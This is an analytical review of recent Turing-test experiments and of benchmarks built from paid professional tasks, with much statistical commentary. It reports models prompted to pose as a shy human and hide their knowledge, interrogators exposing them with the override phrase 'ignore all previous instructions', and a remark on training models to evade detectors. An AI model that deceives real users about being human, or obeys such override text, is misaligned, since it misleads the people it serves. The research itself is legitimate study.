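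The participants were 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as witness. The interrogator chatted with a human and a machine in side-by-side windows and had up to five minutes to decide which was the human. Messages were limited to 300 characters, and the software delayed the machine's replies so that its speed wouldn't give it away. The analysis covered 1,023 games with a median length of eight messages, so a typical witness sent about four.

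The four machines were GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o from OpenAI, LLaMa-3.1-405B from Meta, and Eliza. In the plain prompt, Jones and Bergen told a model that it was about to take part in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator it was human. They also gave it recent news, the human players' instructions, and facts the players would have in common, such as the fee for taking part or that term's psychology courses. In the persona prompt, they added a character, an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. They had chosen this character, and the two models that played it, after trying five prompts and seven models in an exploratory study.

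The table shows the machines' win rates.

| Machine | Online participants | Students | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 76% | 69% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona | 65% | 45% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, plain | 47% | 26% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, plain | 42% | 28% | 36% |
| Eliza | 27% | 18% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, plain | 25% | 17% | 21% |

The 76 per cent in the top row comes from 111 wins in 147 games. Another 147 interrogators would have produced a somewhat different figure, and a confidence interval estimates how different. The standard error of a proportion p from n games is √(p(1 − p)/n), which here is √(0.755 × 0.245 / 147), or about 0.035. The 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed figure, from about 69 to 82 per cent, which is well above 50. The formula assumes that the games are independent, which is nearly true here because each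 interrogator met this machine only once, although the same person could be the human witness in several games.

Interrogators chose GPT-4.5 with its persona as the human, over the real person they were also talking to, about three times in four.

### When 50 per cent is a pass

LLaMa's results are harder to interpret. Jones and Bergen counted a machine as passing if its win rate was not significantly below 50 per cent. If bored interrogators guessed at random, every machine would pass, including one that typed random letters. They included Eliza to rule this out. Interrogators picked the human over Eliza 77 per cent of the time, so most of them must have been paying attention, and five minutes was long enough to expose a bad imitation.

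GPT-4o with the plain prompt is probably a better control than Eliza, which Jones and Bergen relied on for this check. Telling a person from a 1960s program shows only that interrogators could detect a large difference. GPT-4o writes fluently and can discuss almost anything, but interrogators still identified it as a machine about four times in five.

A control shows that the experiment could have detected a difference, but not how small a difference. When LLaMa played its persona against the students, it won 49 of 108 games, with a 95 per cent interval of 36 to 55 per cent. LLaMa passed because the interval includes 50 per cent, but it also includes 36 per cent, and at that rate the students would have been right almost two times in three.

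The rule also makes passing easier in a small experiment. GPT-4.5 with the plain prompt won 32 of 76 games against online participants, which is 42 per cent and not significantly below chance. If the same 42 per cent had come from 300 games, the confidence interval would have run from 37 to 48 per cent, and the model would have failed. Testers can avoid this by setting a minimum win rate beforehand, say 45 per cent, and playing enough games to rule out anything lower. With that minimum, GPT-4.5 with the persona prompt would pass with either group, while LLaMa with the persona prompt would pass only with the online participants.

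### Fifteen minutes instead of five

Four answers from each witness is little evidence, and Jones and Bergen ran a third study with a 15-minute limit. They recruited 205 people through Prolific and didn't let anyone finish early. The participants played 396 games, and the median conversation had 22 messages. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona prompt.

GPT-5 won 89 of 150 games (59 per cent), LLaMa 84 of 151 (56 per cent) and Eliza 16 of 95 (17 per cent). Both language models passed again, though the difference between GPT-5's win rate and 50 per cent was only just statistically significant.

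GPT-5's 59 per cent is lower than the 76 per cent that GPT-4.5 achieved in the shorter games, but the model changed along with the time limit, so the difference doesn't show that the extra ten minutes helped the interrogators. The comparison is fairer for LLaMa, because the model, the persona and the source of participants stayed the same. Its win rate fell from 65 to 56 per cent, which is only weak evidence that time helped, since a change that large would turn up in about one pair of experiments in nine even if time made no difference. The five-minute games provide a little more evidence, because interrogators who talked for longer were better at catching LLaMa. Within the 15-minute games, however, the number of messages had no effect on accuracy.

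Extra time may well help interrogators a little, but tripling it to fifteen minutes did not get them above chance against either model. This rules out the simplest explanation of the first result, that people were too rushed. Fifteen minutes is still short, though, and the result does not cover tests with no time limit or with expert interrogators.

### What the interrogators asked

Turing's imaginary interrogator asks for a sonnet, a sum and a chess move. The real ones mostly made small talk. In 61 per cent of the five-minute games they asked about things like the witness's job or what they had been doing that day, and in 50 per cent they asked about opinions, feelings or experiences, or tried out the witness's sense of humour. They asked outright whether the witness was human in 19 per cent. Only 12 per cent of games included a question that tested knowledge or reasoning. (One game could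 fall into several categories.)

This limits what a win can show about general intelligence, because "how's your day going" is not the kind of quick probe Dennett had in mind. The test allowed hard questions, and the machine had no guarantee of avoiding them, but in most games the interrogator didn't ask any.

The most accurate interrogators said something strange, such as a line of random letters, or tried a "jailbreak", a message meant to make a model drop its instructions. The usual one is "ignore all previous instructions". A person will probably laugh at this or ask what the interrogator means, while a model may obey. Jones and Bergen warn that few interrogators tried these approaches, and that those who did may have been better at the game anyway.

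Questions about the weather and about human experiences were among the least useful. In Jones and Bergen's 2024 study, interrogators who asked about human experiences had been right 75 per cent of the time, well above average. The two studies used different models and formats, so the comparison is rough, but this approach may have stopped working, since models have learnt from a great deal of writing about experiences such as falling in love.

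When interrogators explained their verdicts, 27 per cent of their reasons were about style, such as a typo or a casual phrase, and 23 per cent were about how the conversation flowed. Style is a poor guide when the machine has been instructed to write casually. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, found the same weakness in an untimed Finnish test, where judges who relied on colloquial language were wrong more often than right. Interrogators in San Diego were most accurate when they cited how a witness handled questions, for example by always turning them back on the interrogator, or when they judged a witness human because there was something the witness didn't know.

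That last reason would have puzzled Turing's contemporaries. Suppose a judge asks both witnesses for the Estonian word for "hedgehog", and one answers "siil" while the other answers "no idea lol". Fifty years ago the correct answer would have suggested an educated person, because no program could have given it. Today the witness who doesn't know is probably the human, because almost any chatbot can give the word and almost nobody outside Estonia can.

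A machine has to hide some of its knowledge to pass as human. In their prompt, Jones and Bergen told GPT-4 not to be too knowledgeable, especially about languages and maths. Turing mentioned such disguises only for arithmetic. If machines now need them in most subjects that people learn from books, a short conversation will show an interrogator very little of the breadth that general intelligence is supposed to consist of.

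### The shy nineteen-year-old

The persona raised GPT-4.5's win rate from 36 to 73 per cent. Gonçalves holds that coaching disqualifies a player, which would rule out the higher figure. Jones and Bergen think it should count, because every program needs some instructions and a language model without any would fail by admitting that it was an AI. They add that developers could train the same behaviour into the model, which would then play the game in the same way without a prompt to object to.

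The second reason is better because it shows that the distinction between what the model can do and what the prompt makes it do is less clear than it looks. The prompt contains no answers to the interrogator's questions, so the model still has to infer what an introverted young person would say about, for example, a flatmate's terrible cooking.

The prompt does supply a judgement about which sort of character will convince people. Bergen says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models can appear human-like, but may be less able "to figure out what it would take to appear human-like". That is a real gap in their abilities, because the plain prompt told GPT-4.5 what the game was and what it had to achieve, and a clever person with the same information would have thought of playing dumb. How later models do with only the plain prompt is more interesting than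 whether they can win with a good script. Segersven and Henttonen had GPT-5.2 write its own instructions, and it passed with them.

The character, a shy teenager who spends too much time online, also has a good excuse for short answers and for not knowing things, as did the therapist, the paranoid patient and the boy from Ukraine. Jones and Bergen go too far when they argue that such tricks can't be enough in a three-party test because the machine has to seem more human than a real person at least half the time. If interrogators judge largely by style, a machine with the right style will beat a retired teacher who writes in full sentences, whatever else either of them can do.

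The table supports a more modest version of their argument, that a machine needed both a humanlike manner and the ability to follow a conversation to win. Eliza had a little of the manner, since some interrogators chose it as the human because it was sarcastic or because they didn't think an AI would be so rude. But it couldn't follow a conversation, and it usually lost. GPT-4o could, but without a persona it presumably sounded like a chatbot, and it lost just as often.

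Jones and Bergen also wonder whether people would have matched GPT-4.5 if they too had been told to play an introverted 19-year-old. The online participants were 39 on average and had no coaching. An experiment with coached human witnesses would show how much of GPT-4.5's 73 per cent came from the model and how much from the character.

### Differences that people miss

Interrogators may fail to pick out the machine because nothing in its messages gives it away, in which case no one could do better than chance, or because they miss clues that would let a better judge identify it. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond pass or fail* that the result of a Turing test doesn't show which of these happened.

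The San Diego games belong to the second case. In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) tested whether various programs could identify the conversation with a human witness in each of 557 pairs from the five-minute games. The original interrogators had been right in 55 per cent of these games, while GPTZero, a commercial detector, was right in 89 per cent. GPTZero estimates how likely a language model would be to produce each word, given the words before it, and classifies text that is predictable throughout as machine-written.

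The persona prompt hardly affected GPTZero, but it did fool other language models. Claude Opus 4.6 was right 96 per cent of the time when the machine had no persona and 59 per cent when it had one. GPT-5.5 fell from 93 to 58 per cent, and the human interrogators from 69 to 40 per cent. The persona seems to disguise the things a reader notices, such as tone and what the witness claims to know, but leave the statistical pattern of the words mostly intact. Both language models recognised Eliza every time, while GPTZero was right in only 59 per cent of those games, because Eliza's sentences don't come from a language model.

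Zhao and colleagues found a similar gap with single written answers instead of conversations. People and GPT models explained what happened in short stories about lies, irony and misunderstandings, and more than 3,800 people tried to tell the answers apart. A simple statistical model that used features such as length, typos and punctuation separated people's answers from GPT-5's with 92.5 per cent accuracy. The human judges did better than chance but much worse than the statistical model. On a scale where 0 means guessing, they scored 1.36 when looking for GPT-4's answer and 0.77 when looking for GPT-5's. GPT-5 scored 2.09 at spotting GPT-5's answers.

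These machines are indistinguishable from humans only in the sense that people chatting with them can't tell the difference. That is the right standard for Turing's purposes, since his interrogator was a person, and a habit of punctuation is not evidence of whether a machine can think. For a dating site that wants to keep bots out, it matters more whether a detector can identify them. The results there are fairly encouraging, at least until somebody trains a model to get past the detector.

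### A test of seeming human

Bergen concludes that the Turing test increasingly measures humanlikeness rather than intelligence. He says machines can already answer many questions faster and more accurately than people can, and that GPT-4.5 won by making the kinds of mistakes a person would make. The evidence about what interrogators asked supports him. But his conclusion applies to the test as people now play it, because an interrogator who asked harder questions would be measuring something else.

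Jones and Bergen explain that interrogators judge "humanlikeness" by comparing each witness with their own ideas of what people and AIs are like. Those ideas can be wrong, and they change. Someone who had used a stiff, polite chatbot the week before might well decide that a stiff, polite stranger was also a chatbot. In the two-party study, interrogators took real people for machines a third of the time.

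A machine can seem more human than people do. A perfect imitation of an ordinary person would win half its games, because interrogators could only guess. GPT-4.5 won 73 per cent, so interrogators must have noticed some difference between it and the people, and misread it. Jones and Bergen reply that people also differ in how human they seem, and that a charming or funny person might win most of their games against other people. That is fair, and it means GPT-4.5 was better than a typical person at seeming human.

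People who knew chatbots well mostly did no better in the San Diego studies, although they should have if the trouble lies in people's expectations. How often interrogators used chatbots and how much they said they knew about language models had no consistent effect on their accuracy, in either five-minute or fifteen-minute conversations. One likely reason is that everyday use teaches people what a chatbot sounds like when it is being helpful, and a model playing a bored teenager sounds very different. Zhao and colleagues found that frequent users were better at picking out GPT-5's answer from a pair, but they detected no such advantage among participants who had to pick out the human's answer instead.

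There is some evidence that practice helps if people find out when they are wrong. In Jones and Bergen's first public test, *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), players learnt after each round whether the witness was a person or a machine. Those who had completed more games were more accurate, though this may be partly because people who are good at a game keep playing it. Players who knew more about language models were also more accurate. But in the three-party games, nobody learnt the answer after a round, so an interrogator who confidently chose the slangy teenager had no reason to choose differently next time. Interrogators who met GPT-4.5's persona were wrong in 73 per cent of those games.

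## When the interrogator has more time, more knowledge or a personal tie

The San Diego interrogators questioned strangers for at most fifteen minutes and mostly made small talk. Someone who had a whole afternoon, or who knew the human witness well, might do much better. Researchers have tried several such changes, but most of the experiments were small, and they often changed more than one thing at once.

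### No time limit

Temtsin and colleagues let interrogators at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand take as long as they liked. Each interrogator used two laptops, one connected to a person in another room and the other to GPT-4-Turbo. The interrogators correctly identified the human and the computer in 36 of 37 games.

The experimenters also ran Turing's original game, in which a man pretends to be a woman. Interrogators were right in only 16 of 37 games, so the men fooled them in 21. (One sentence in the paper's results swaps 16 and 21, but the abstract and tables agree with the figures here.) Under Turing's rule, the machine had to fool interrogators about as often as the men did, but it fooled only one.

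The man's game also shows the pass mark Turing's rule sets in practice. Interrogators were right 43 per cent of the time, with a 95 per cent interval of 28 to 59 per cent, so the men won 57 per cent of their games. The interval includes 50, so with these players Turing's rule and the chance rule set much the same pass mark. GPT-4.5's 73 per cent would beat the men's 57, though this compares New Zealand interrogators with American ones.

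The timings of Temtsin and colleagues' games cast doubt on their suggestion that short time limits may explain why machines have passed elsewhere. Half the games against GPT-4-Turbo ended within 12 minutes, so most of these interrogators could have finished within the 15-minute limit under which GPT-5 won 59 per cent of its games. They had little more time than Jones and Bergen's interrogators but did far better, so something other than time must account for most of the difference.

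The most likely cause is the machine. GPT-4-Turbo is an older model than GPT-4.5 or GPT-5, and the experimenters chose it over GPT-4 because it was cheaper. Their prompt asked for formal language, answers of up to two sentences and frequent grammatical errors, an unusual combination for a student. In San Diego, GPT-4o with no persona lost about 80% of its five-minute games, so a GPT-4 model that sounds like a chatbot can evidently lose quickly whether or not there is a time limit.

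The setting also differed. In Christchurch, the players sat in supervised rooms, where phone calls could not interrupt them, and first practised on a dummy chatbot. They all belonged to the same university, so an interrogator could have asked where to get good coffee on campus. The prompt told GPT-4-Turbo that it was a student there but gave it no facts about the university, whereas Jones and Bergen gave their models some of the players' shared knowledge. To isolate the effect of time, an experimenter would have to keep the machine, the prompt and the pool of players the same, and randomly assign interrogators to five minutes or no limit.

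Temtsin and colleagues tested whether longer games produced more correct verdicts and found no significant effect. This result doesn't support their explanation, but it isn't strong evidence against it. Interrogators made only one mistake against the machine, so accuracy hardly varied and any effect of game length would be hard to detect. The interrogators also chose when to stop. People tend to stop early when the answer is obvious and continue when they are unsure, so the long games are often the hard ones, which can hide a real benefit from extra time.

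There is still good reason to drop the time limit, because a machine can use up a fixed period with long answers, leaving the interrogator fewer questions. For planning, Temtsin and colleagues recommend allowing about 44 minutes per game, which would have covered 97 per cent of their man-and-woman games.

In another, smaller experiment, Restrepo Echavarría ran ten three-party games of seven minutes each with ChatGPT-4, and the interrogators identified it in nine. They said they could tell because its answers were more intelligent than the person's. Giunti (2025), in *ChatGPT-4 in the Turing Test*, disputes the conclusion that ChatGPT-4 fails the test.

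The dispute is partly about what ten games can show. If interrogators were guessing, the probability of exactly nine right answers would be 10 × (1/2)¹⁰, or 0.98 per cent, which is a good reason to think they weren't guessing. That figure is not the probability that ChatGPT-4 can pass, which depends on more than these ten games. The interrogators' long-run success rate is also uncertain, since nine out of ten is compatible with any rate from about 56 to over 99 per cent. If the true rate were 70 per cent, the figure in Turing's prediction, ten games would still produce nine or more correct verdicts about 15 per cent of the time. The experiment therefore can't distinguish a machine that people nearly always catch from one that does as well as Turing expected machines to do by 2000.

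### Reading instead of asking

A live interrogator can follow up a weak answer. One way to measure how much this helps is to have people judge transcripts without being able to ask questions. In *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans*, Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024) showed 109 students transcripts from Jones and Bergen's first public test. The original interrogators had been right about these witnesses 64.8 per cent of the time, compared with 48.6 per cent for the readers.

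These figures may exaggerate the value of live questioning, because the two groups differed. The original players had come to the game through social media, presumably because they liked the idea, while the readers were undergraduates earning course credit. In a second study, reported in *Judging the Judges*, Rathi, Bergen and Jones recruited both groups from the same pool of students and ran the two halves side by side. This time the live interrogators were right in 64 per cent of cases and the readers in 60 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The advantage in the first study therefore probably came largely from who took part. Live questioning may still help a little, since the live interrogators did somewhat better with machine witnesses (60 per cent against 53).

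The choice of questions may still matter, because the readers saw the answers to whatever the live interrogators had asked and so were helped by the same good questions and held back by the same poor ones. Someone who would only have asked about the weather loses little by not being able to ask questions, but an expert might lose much more. Experimenters could check this by giving ordinary readers the transcripts of an expert's games. If the readers did as well as the expert, the skill would lie in asking the questions, and if they did much worse, it would lie in judging the answers.

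In the first study, readers surprisingly did worse on longer transcripts. The researchers attribute this to interrogators ending conversations early when a witness had said something revealing, which made the short transcripts easier to judge. The same thing may have happened in Christchurch.

Language models vary widely in how well they can tell from a transcript whether a witness is human. In the 2024 study, GPT-4 judged 36.4 per cent of the witnesses correctly, much worse than chance. It judged the best GPT-4 witness to be human 71 per cent of the time, but real people only 35 per cent of the time. Two years later, in the benchmark by Hager and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 judged about 78 per cent of the pairs of conversations correctly overall and GPT-5.5 about 76 per cent, much better than the people who had held those conversations. The newer models did this without asking any questions,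 though they may have had an unfair advantage because their training could have included text written by the older models they were judging.

Longer conversations did not steadily improve the accuracy of either the models or the people. Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025) found something similar in *The Collective Turing Test*. They showed 203 people real Reddit threads next to model-written threads on the same subject. The readers picked the real thread 61 per cent of the time, and thread length had no significant effect overall. Readers were right less often when the fake thread came from Llama 3 (56 per cent) than from GPT-4o (66 per cent), perhaps because OpenAI trained GPT-4o to be a polite assistant and Reddit users are often impolite.

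### Voices and group chats

To pass as human in speech, a machine needs a convincing voice as well as convincing words. In *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested nine spoken-dialogue systems, including versions of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Volunteers talked to the systems in a recording studio, usually for 20 to 60 seconds. Then 397 people playing an online game listened to recordings of these and other dialogues and said whether the second speaker was a person.

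The listeners were right about 73 per cent of the time overall, and about 84 per cent of the time when the speaker was one of the nine systems. No system passed as human in more than 31 per cent of trials. The listeners asked no questions, and the researchers had removed some of the easier clues by discarding recordings in which a system identified itself as an AI and by evening out the pauses and volume.

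A second group of people rated the recordings on 18 qualities. The systems came close to people in keeping track of the conversation and moving logically from one remark to the next. They did worse on rhythm, stress and emotion, and they agreed too eagerly. A typical reply might call a speaker's five-day trip to Korea "absolutely amazing". Most of these weaknesses have to do with sounding human rather than with thinking, and Turing left voices out of his test to separate the two. The result is reassuring about fraudulent phone calls, at least from systems of 2025, but it is little help in judging general intelligence.

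Another variation puts several players in one conversation. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!*, Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues (2026) had 17 people and a number of AI agents chat for three minutes in online rooms of four. Players didn't know how many people were in a room. They had no set topic and could post whenever they liked. At the end, every person and agent had to say which of the others were human. The people's accuracy was 72.1 per cent and the agents' was 46.9 per cent.

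The 72 per cent is less impressive than it sounds. In one of the paper's two descriptions of the scoring, an answer counted as correct only if it named all the humans in the room and nobody else. With three other players there are eight possible answers, so guessing would succeed 12.5 per cent of the time, and 72 per cent would be remarkable. But the paper also says that when people labelled a player human, they were right only half the time, and that they found 65.8 per cent of the humans. Those figures suggest that the researchers scored each label separately.

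Suppose they did. The published figures then fit together if, out of every 1,000 labels, 279 were given to people and 721 to machines. The judges recognised 184 of the people and missed 95. They also took 184 machines for people, which makes 279 mistakes and 721 right answers, or 72.1 per cent. The participants weren't guessing blindly, because half of those they labelled human were human, compared with 28 per cent of players overall. But on this reading, their accuracy was no higher than if they had called everyone a machine, which would also have given 721 right answers.

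The machines were also fairly easy opponents. They were small models that anyone can download, with about 7 to 20 billion parameters, and their messages were more than three times as long as the people's, which averaged about five words. Thirteen of the 17 people also worked or studied in computing. The experiment shows that a group test can be run over the internet at low cost, but it doesn't show whether a group makes a strong model easier or harder to find.

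### Friends as judges

Unlike a stranger, a friend knows how a particular person talks, not just how people talk in general. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, designed the Personal Imitation Game to test whether a machine could pass as a specific person. The interrogator chats for up to ten minutes with two players, someone they know (the target) and an impersonator, and has to say which is which.

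The researchers first ran the game with groups of three people who knew each other well. Interrogators recognised the target in 17 of 30 rounds, which is about what guessing would produce. A correct answer earned them $5, but the rules took away much of their advantage. The players had to discuss a set topic, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, and an interrogator who asked unrelated personal questions could lose the prize. Without that rule, interrogators could have settled most rounds quickly by asking a question such as "What did I give you for your birthday last year?" The game therefore tests whether people recognise a friend's manner, with little help from what they know about each other.

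A close friend also makes a good impersonator. Interrogators were wrong in all three rounds in the closest of the ten groups, but right in every round in the next two closest groups.

For the machine's turn, the researchers built a system on Gemini 1.5 Pro to imitate the paper's lead author. It could search an archive of 434,085 messages from his conversations since 2013. It also had the results of his personality test, a description of his writing style and a 2,400-word autobiography he wrote in an hour. The interrogators were 20 friends and colleagues who had known him for 2 to 13 years. Nobody told them beforehand that one of the players was a machine.

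In ten rounds, the system took the author's place and a friend of his played the impersonator. Interrogators chose the system over the friend in seven of those rounds. In another 20 rounds, the system played against the author himself, and interrogators chose the author in 13.

Neither result differs significantly from an even split, so Wellyanto and colleagues don't conclude that the system was more convincing than the friends but less convincing than the author. A fair coin comes up heads at least seven times in ten tosses about 17 per cent of the time. The 95 per cent interval for the system's success against the friends runs from 40 to 89 per cent, so the friends may have been the better impersonators. The interval for the author's success against the system runs from 43 to 82 per cent.

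A ten-round experiment would probably have missed even a large difference. Its result is significant at the usual level only if interrogators choose the same player at least nine times. If the system's true win rate against the author's friends were 70 per cent, it would reach nine wins in only about 15 per cent of such experiments. The researchers would need roughly 50 rounds to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an advantage of that size, and about 85 if the true rate were 65 per cent, which is what the author achieved against the system.

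More rounds would still involve only one man. A very distinctive writing style may make someone easier to imitate, or it may make a bad imitation more likely. In the rounds he played against the system, the author also had to hold two conversations at once, which may have made him seem less like himself.

The interrogators' comments are more informative than the scores. Several noticed that the system overdid the author's habits. It used too many emojis, and one friend saw it open with "Yo bruh" three times in the same format. Another recognised the real author because he mentioned New Orleans, where they had been to a bachelor party. The system had access to the same exchange but did not use it. A personal tie should give an interrogator this sort of knowledge, but here it came up by accident.

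When the researchers asked afterwards whether any player might have been an AI, 6 of the 20 said they had suspected it. In an ordinary Turing test, all 20 would have been looking for one. The machine's task is easier when people don't know to look for it, but this is also closer to everyday life, where few people wonder whether a machine wrote a friend's message.

The Individual Turing Test, a project described by Wellyanto and colleagues, provides better evidence that a personal tie helps. Its researchers also worked from about ten years of one volunteer's private messages, and asked judges to rank possible replies by how plausibly they came from the volunteer. The imitations failed with acquaintances and did far better with strangers. Both groups judged the same kind of imitation, so the difference is easier to attribute to the tie. But imitating one person for people who know them is harder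 than passing as a human. Most of the judges couldn't do it either, so a machine that failed might still be as intelligent as any of them.

### Judges who know what to look for

Rapaport may be right that current systems fail with expert judges, but no published test seems to have had trained or expert interrogators question a leading model of 2025 or 2026. Temtsin and colleagues deliberately excluded experts, turning away people from the computer science and philosophy departments, in line with Turing's rule for his jury.

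The nearest evidence is about familiarity with AI, and it is mixed. Among people who listened to recorded speech, those who said they were most familiar with AI were right 78.8 per cent of the time, and the least familiar 64.2 per cent. Younger listeners also did better, so age may explain some of the gap. The speech systems still sounded like assistants, which may be why regular users caught them more often. Familiarity made no consistent difference in the typed games from San Diego, and the transcript readers who knew most about language models did no better than the rest. But familiarity is far from expertise, since using a chatbot every day does not teach someone how to interrogate one.

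People who have bet on the Turing test or made forecasts about it have usually wanted a much harder version than the ones researchers run. The best-known example is a 2002 bet between the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who thinks a machine will pass by 2029, and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, who thinks it won't. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), $20,000 is at stake, and the winner chooses a charity to receive it.

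*A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out the rules for a test run by a committee of three. Kurzweil and Kapor, or their stand-ins, are two of its members and together choose the third. The committee then appoints three judges and three human witnesses whom the judges don't know. Each judge interviews the computer and each of the three people by text for two hours, which makes eight hours per judge and 24 hours in all. The computer and the people may invent their life histories.

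To pass, the computer must convince at least two of the three judges that it is human. Each judge also ranks the four candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human), and the computer's median rank must also be at least as high as the medians of two of the three people. For example, if the judges rank the computer 2, 3 and 4, its median is 3. If the people's medians are 4, 2 and 1, the computer beats two of them and meets the second requirement.

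If a machine were so good that the judges could only rank the four candidates at random, it would still pass the ranking part in only 9 trials out of 16, or 56 per cent of the time. Its result therefore depends heavily on how many trials it gets. The rules require at least three per session but don't say how many the computer has to pass, so the committee would have to settle that before the first interview. The committee also chooses the judges. They don't have to be experts, but Kapor or his representative on the committee can argue for difficult ones.

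The bet is still open, and no session appears to have taken place. Kurzweil did not treat Eugene Goostman's supposed pass in 2014 as a win, and said he expected a long run of doubtful claims. On the forecasting site Metaculus, Barnett (2020) asks in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* whether a machine will win the bet for Kurzweil. In October 2025 forecasters put the chance at 85 per cent.

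A second question, Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022), is also open. It requires all the human participants, including the witnesses, to try to stop the machine from passing. In October 2025, the 175 forecasters' estimate was 10 May 2029.

These are demanding conditions, but the pass mark is low. At least half the judges must rate the machine as more human than at least 20 per cent of the people, which means one person if there are five human witnesses. If nobody could tell the machine from a person, about one judge in six would rank it last. It would therefore satisfy about 83 per cent of the judges, well above the 50 per cent required. A machine could pass while being recognisably less human than most of the people in the test, as long as half the judges ranked someone else last.

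Another Metaculus question, about when a general AI system will arrive, makes passing a two-hour Turing test one of several conditions. According to the wording reproduced on Longterm Wiki, the players can send images and audio files as well as text, and the judges are instructed to ask difficult questions chosen to favour the humans. A single success is enough if Metaculus considers the test well designed.

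A comment on *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines*, a set of predictions from a group of forecasters, calls passing such a test an odd thing to forecast. Skilled judges might still be able to tell an AI from a person long after AI had transformed the economy. An AI that passed might also have little economic effect, because it cost more than the workers it could replace or because using it was illegal. Two hours with a determined expert would test general intelligence much better than five minutes of small talk. But if the expert identified the AI by a stylistic quirk, such as how it used commas, we would still need a separate test of what work it could do.

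## How well AI does tasks taken from paid work

In November 2026 the best AI model completed about 41 per cent of a set of real freelance projects well enough for a paying client to accept. A year earlier the best had completed 2.5 per cent. The projects belong to the Remote Labor Index, one of three benchmarks that draw their tasks from paid work people do on computers. The other two are APEX-Agents, which covers banking, consulting and law, and OpenAI's GDPval. Early in 2026 the same model could score above 70 per cent on one of these benchmarks and below 3 per cent on another, so interpreting a score requires knowing how the testers chose the tasks and judged the results.

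### A quotation for medical equipment

GDPval covers the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 per cent of America's gross domestic product. Within each sector, Patwardhan and colleagues chose the occupations with the highest total wages among those in which at least 60 per cent of tasks were digital, with frequent or important tasks counting for more. GPT-4o decided which tasks were digital. The 44 chosen occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year. Professionals wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, or 1,320 in all. OpenAI has published 220 of them, five per occupation, and the scores are based on those.

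In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a comparison of the three benchmarks written for the research group Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham (2026) summarise one of the published tasks. The model plays an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer and gets a spreadsheet of prices and a prospective client's request for a quotation. It has to find certain World Health Organization standards on the web, make sure the quotation meets them, and return an Excel file.

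A grader then compares this file with a professional's without being told which is which. In the first round of tests, each model attempted every task three times and three graders judged each attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. Each comparison took more than an hour on average.

Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, call it a mistake to choose fields of work by their share of the economy. They argue that AI's impact is very uneven, and that a benchmark for the best models should concentrate on the fields where those models will matter most, such as chip design and biology. Their benchmark does this and deliberately omits government and real estate. This is sensible for an investor deciding which model to back, but less suitable for judging general capability, because leaving out the fields where AI has the least impact may also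 leave out some of the things it does badly.

### An engagement ring and 239 other projects

For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) mostly used work that freelancers had already done. They advertised on Upwork, a website for hiring remote freelancers, and paid an average of $41 for each old project. Each project came with its brief, the files needed to carry it out and the finished work. They collected 550 projects and kept 240 after checking them. The average project had taken a freelancer 28.9 hours and cost $633. A few very large projects raise these averages, and the median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200.

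In one project, a client had an engagement ring with an emerald-cut stone and wanted to see it with a marquise cut, which is pointed at both ends. The AI gets a photograph of the ring and a table of specifications, and must deliver a 3D model of the new ring and realistic pictures of it in rose gold and yellow gold.

Three evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Because the freelancer's version serves as the reference, the evaluators presumably know which work is the AI's, unlike GDPval's graders.

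The index leaves out physical work, teamwork and anything that requires talking to the client. It also leaves out work that evaluators can't easily inspect in a web browser, such as programming the parts of a website that visitors never see. Much of what remains is design, video, audio and 3D modelling.

### One number among 166 files

*APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark built around 33 invented projects, called worlds. For each world, a team of professionals from banking, consulting or law spent five to ten days carrying out the project, with one of them playing the customer. They sent emails, built spreadsheets and made slides, leaving an average of 166 files per world. They then wrote 480 tasks, 160 for each profession, that a model could do only by using those files.

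One of the shortest tasks is to calculate a company's price-earnings ratio, which is its share price divided by its yearly earnings per share. The model has to take the price from a valuation in one file and the earnings from the annual accounts in another, then give the ratio to two decimal places. The division is trivial, but the right figures are harder to find because, according to Brand and Burnham, the folders also contain duplicates and unrelated, half-finished projects.

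Each task has a checklist of one to ten requirements for a good answer, about four on average. A judge model, Gemini 3 Flash, marks each requirement as met or unmet, and the answer passes only if it meets all of them. The best model at launch, also Gemini 3 Flash, met 39.5 per cent of the requirements on an average task but passed only 24 per cent of tasks.

Vidgen and colleagues also had each model attempt every task eight times. Gemini 3 Flash passed 36.7 per cent of the tasks at least once, but only 13.4 per cent all eight times. An employer couldn't rely on a single success, because the model might fail the same task on another attempt.

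### A year of scores

The table shows the best scores at three stages.

| Benchmark | At launch | February 2026 | Later in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 74% (GPT-5.2 Pro) | – |
| Remote Labor Index | 2.5% (Manus) | 4.2% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 41.3% (Claude Fable 5.2, November) |
| APEX-Agents | 24.0% (Gemini 3 Flash) | 30% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 75.5% (Claude Sonnet 5.5, September) |

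GDPval and the Remote Labor Index appeared in autumn 2025, and APEX-Agents in January 2026. GDPval's 74 per cent consists of 60 per cent wins and 14 per cent ties. That score may not be the record, because more models have come out since February. OpenAI may have lost interest in the benchmark, since the score tables in its *GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, include several other tests of professional work but not GDPval.

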